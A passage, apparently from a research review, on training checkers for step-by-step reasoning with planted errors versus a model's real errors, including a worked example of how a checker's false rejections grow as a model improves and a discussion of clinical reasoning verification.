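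Surprisingly, Wu and colleagues did not try replacing the planted errors in the training data with the sibling's errors while keeping the format the same. They had nearly everything they needed, since they had already collected the sibling's errors for testing and a program could check every step in both tasks. They explain that using a model's own errors comes close to reinforcement learning, which their method was meant to avoid. Their experiment therefore shows that a near-perfect match between individual errors isn't enough, but it doesn't show that real errors would have worked better.

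Outside such simple tasks, a model's errors are hard to find. Suppose a model gets 50 of every 1,000 steps wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the wrong steps but also rejects 5% of the right ones. It will reject 45 wrong steps and about 48 right ones, so about half of the supposed errors are false negatives (correct steps labeled as wrong). If the model improves and gets only 10 steps wrong, the checker will reject 9 wrong steps and about 50 right ones, and 85% of the supposed errors will be correct. The same checker can therefore become too inaccurate to use as the model improves. Planted errors avoid this problem, as long as the original step was correct and the alteration really makes it wrong.

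Automatic labels for individual steps are still poor. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained on pseudo-labels (labels assigned automatically, without human checking) had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The best reward model in the comparison had trained on a large amount of additional step-by-step supervision.

Medical reasoning can't be checked with test suites or provers. *EviGen* (2026) uses planted errors to train a checker for the reasoning behind clinical predictions. The checker scored 0.978 at telling correct steps from planted errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper notes that this doesn't fully establish how the checker performs on reasoning that a model writes naturally. Labelling those steps reliably would take medical experts, so the researchers instead compared the checker's rankings with another language model's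 verdicts.

Where experts are scarce, a developer could train the checker mostly on planted errors and have the experts review a random sample of the target's own output. If the checker catches the planted errors but misses ones the experts find, the developer should add those missed errors to the training data first.
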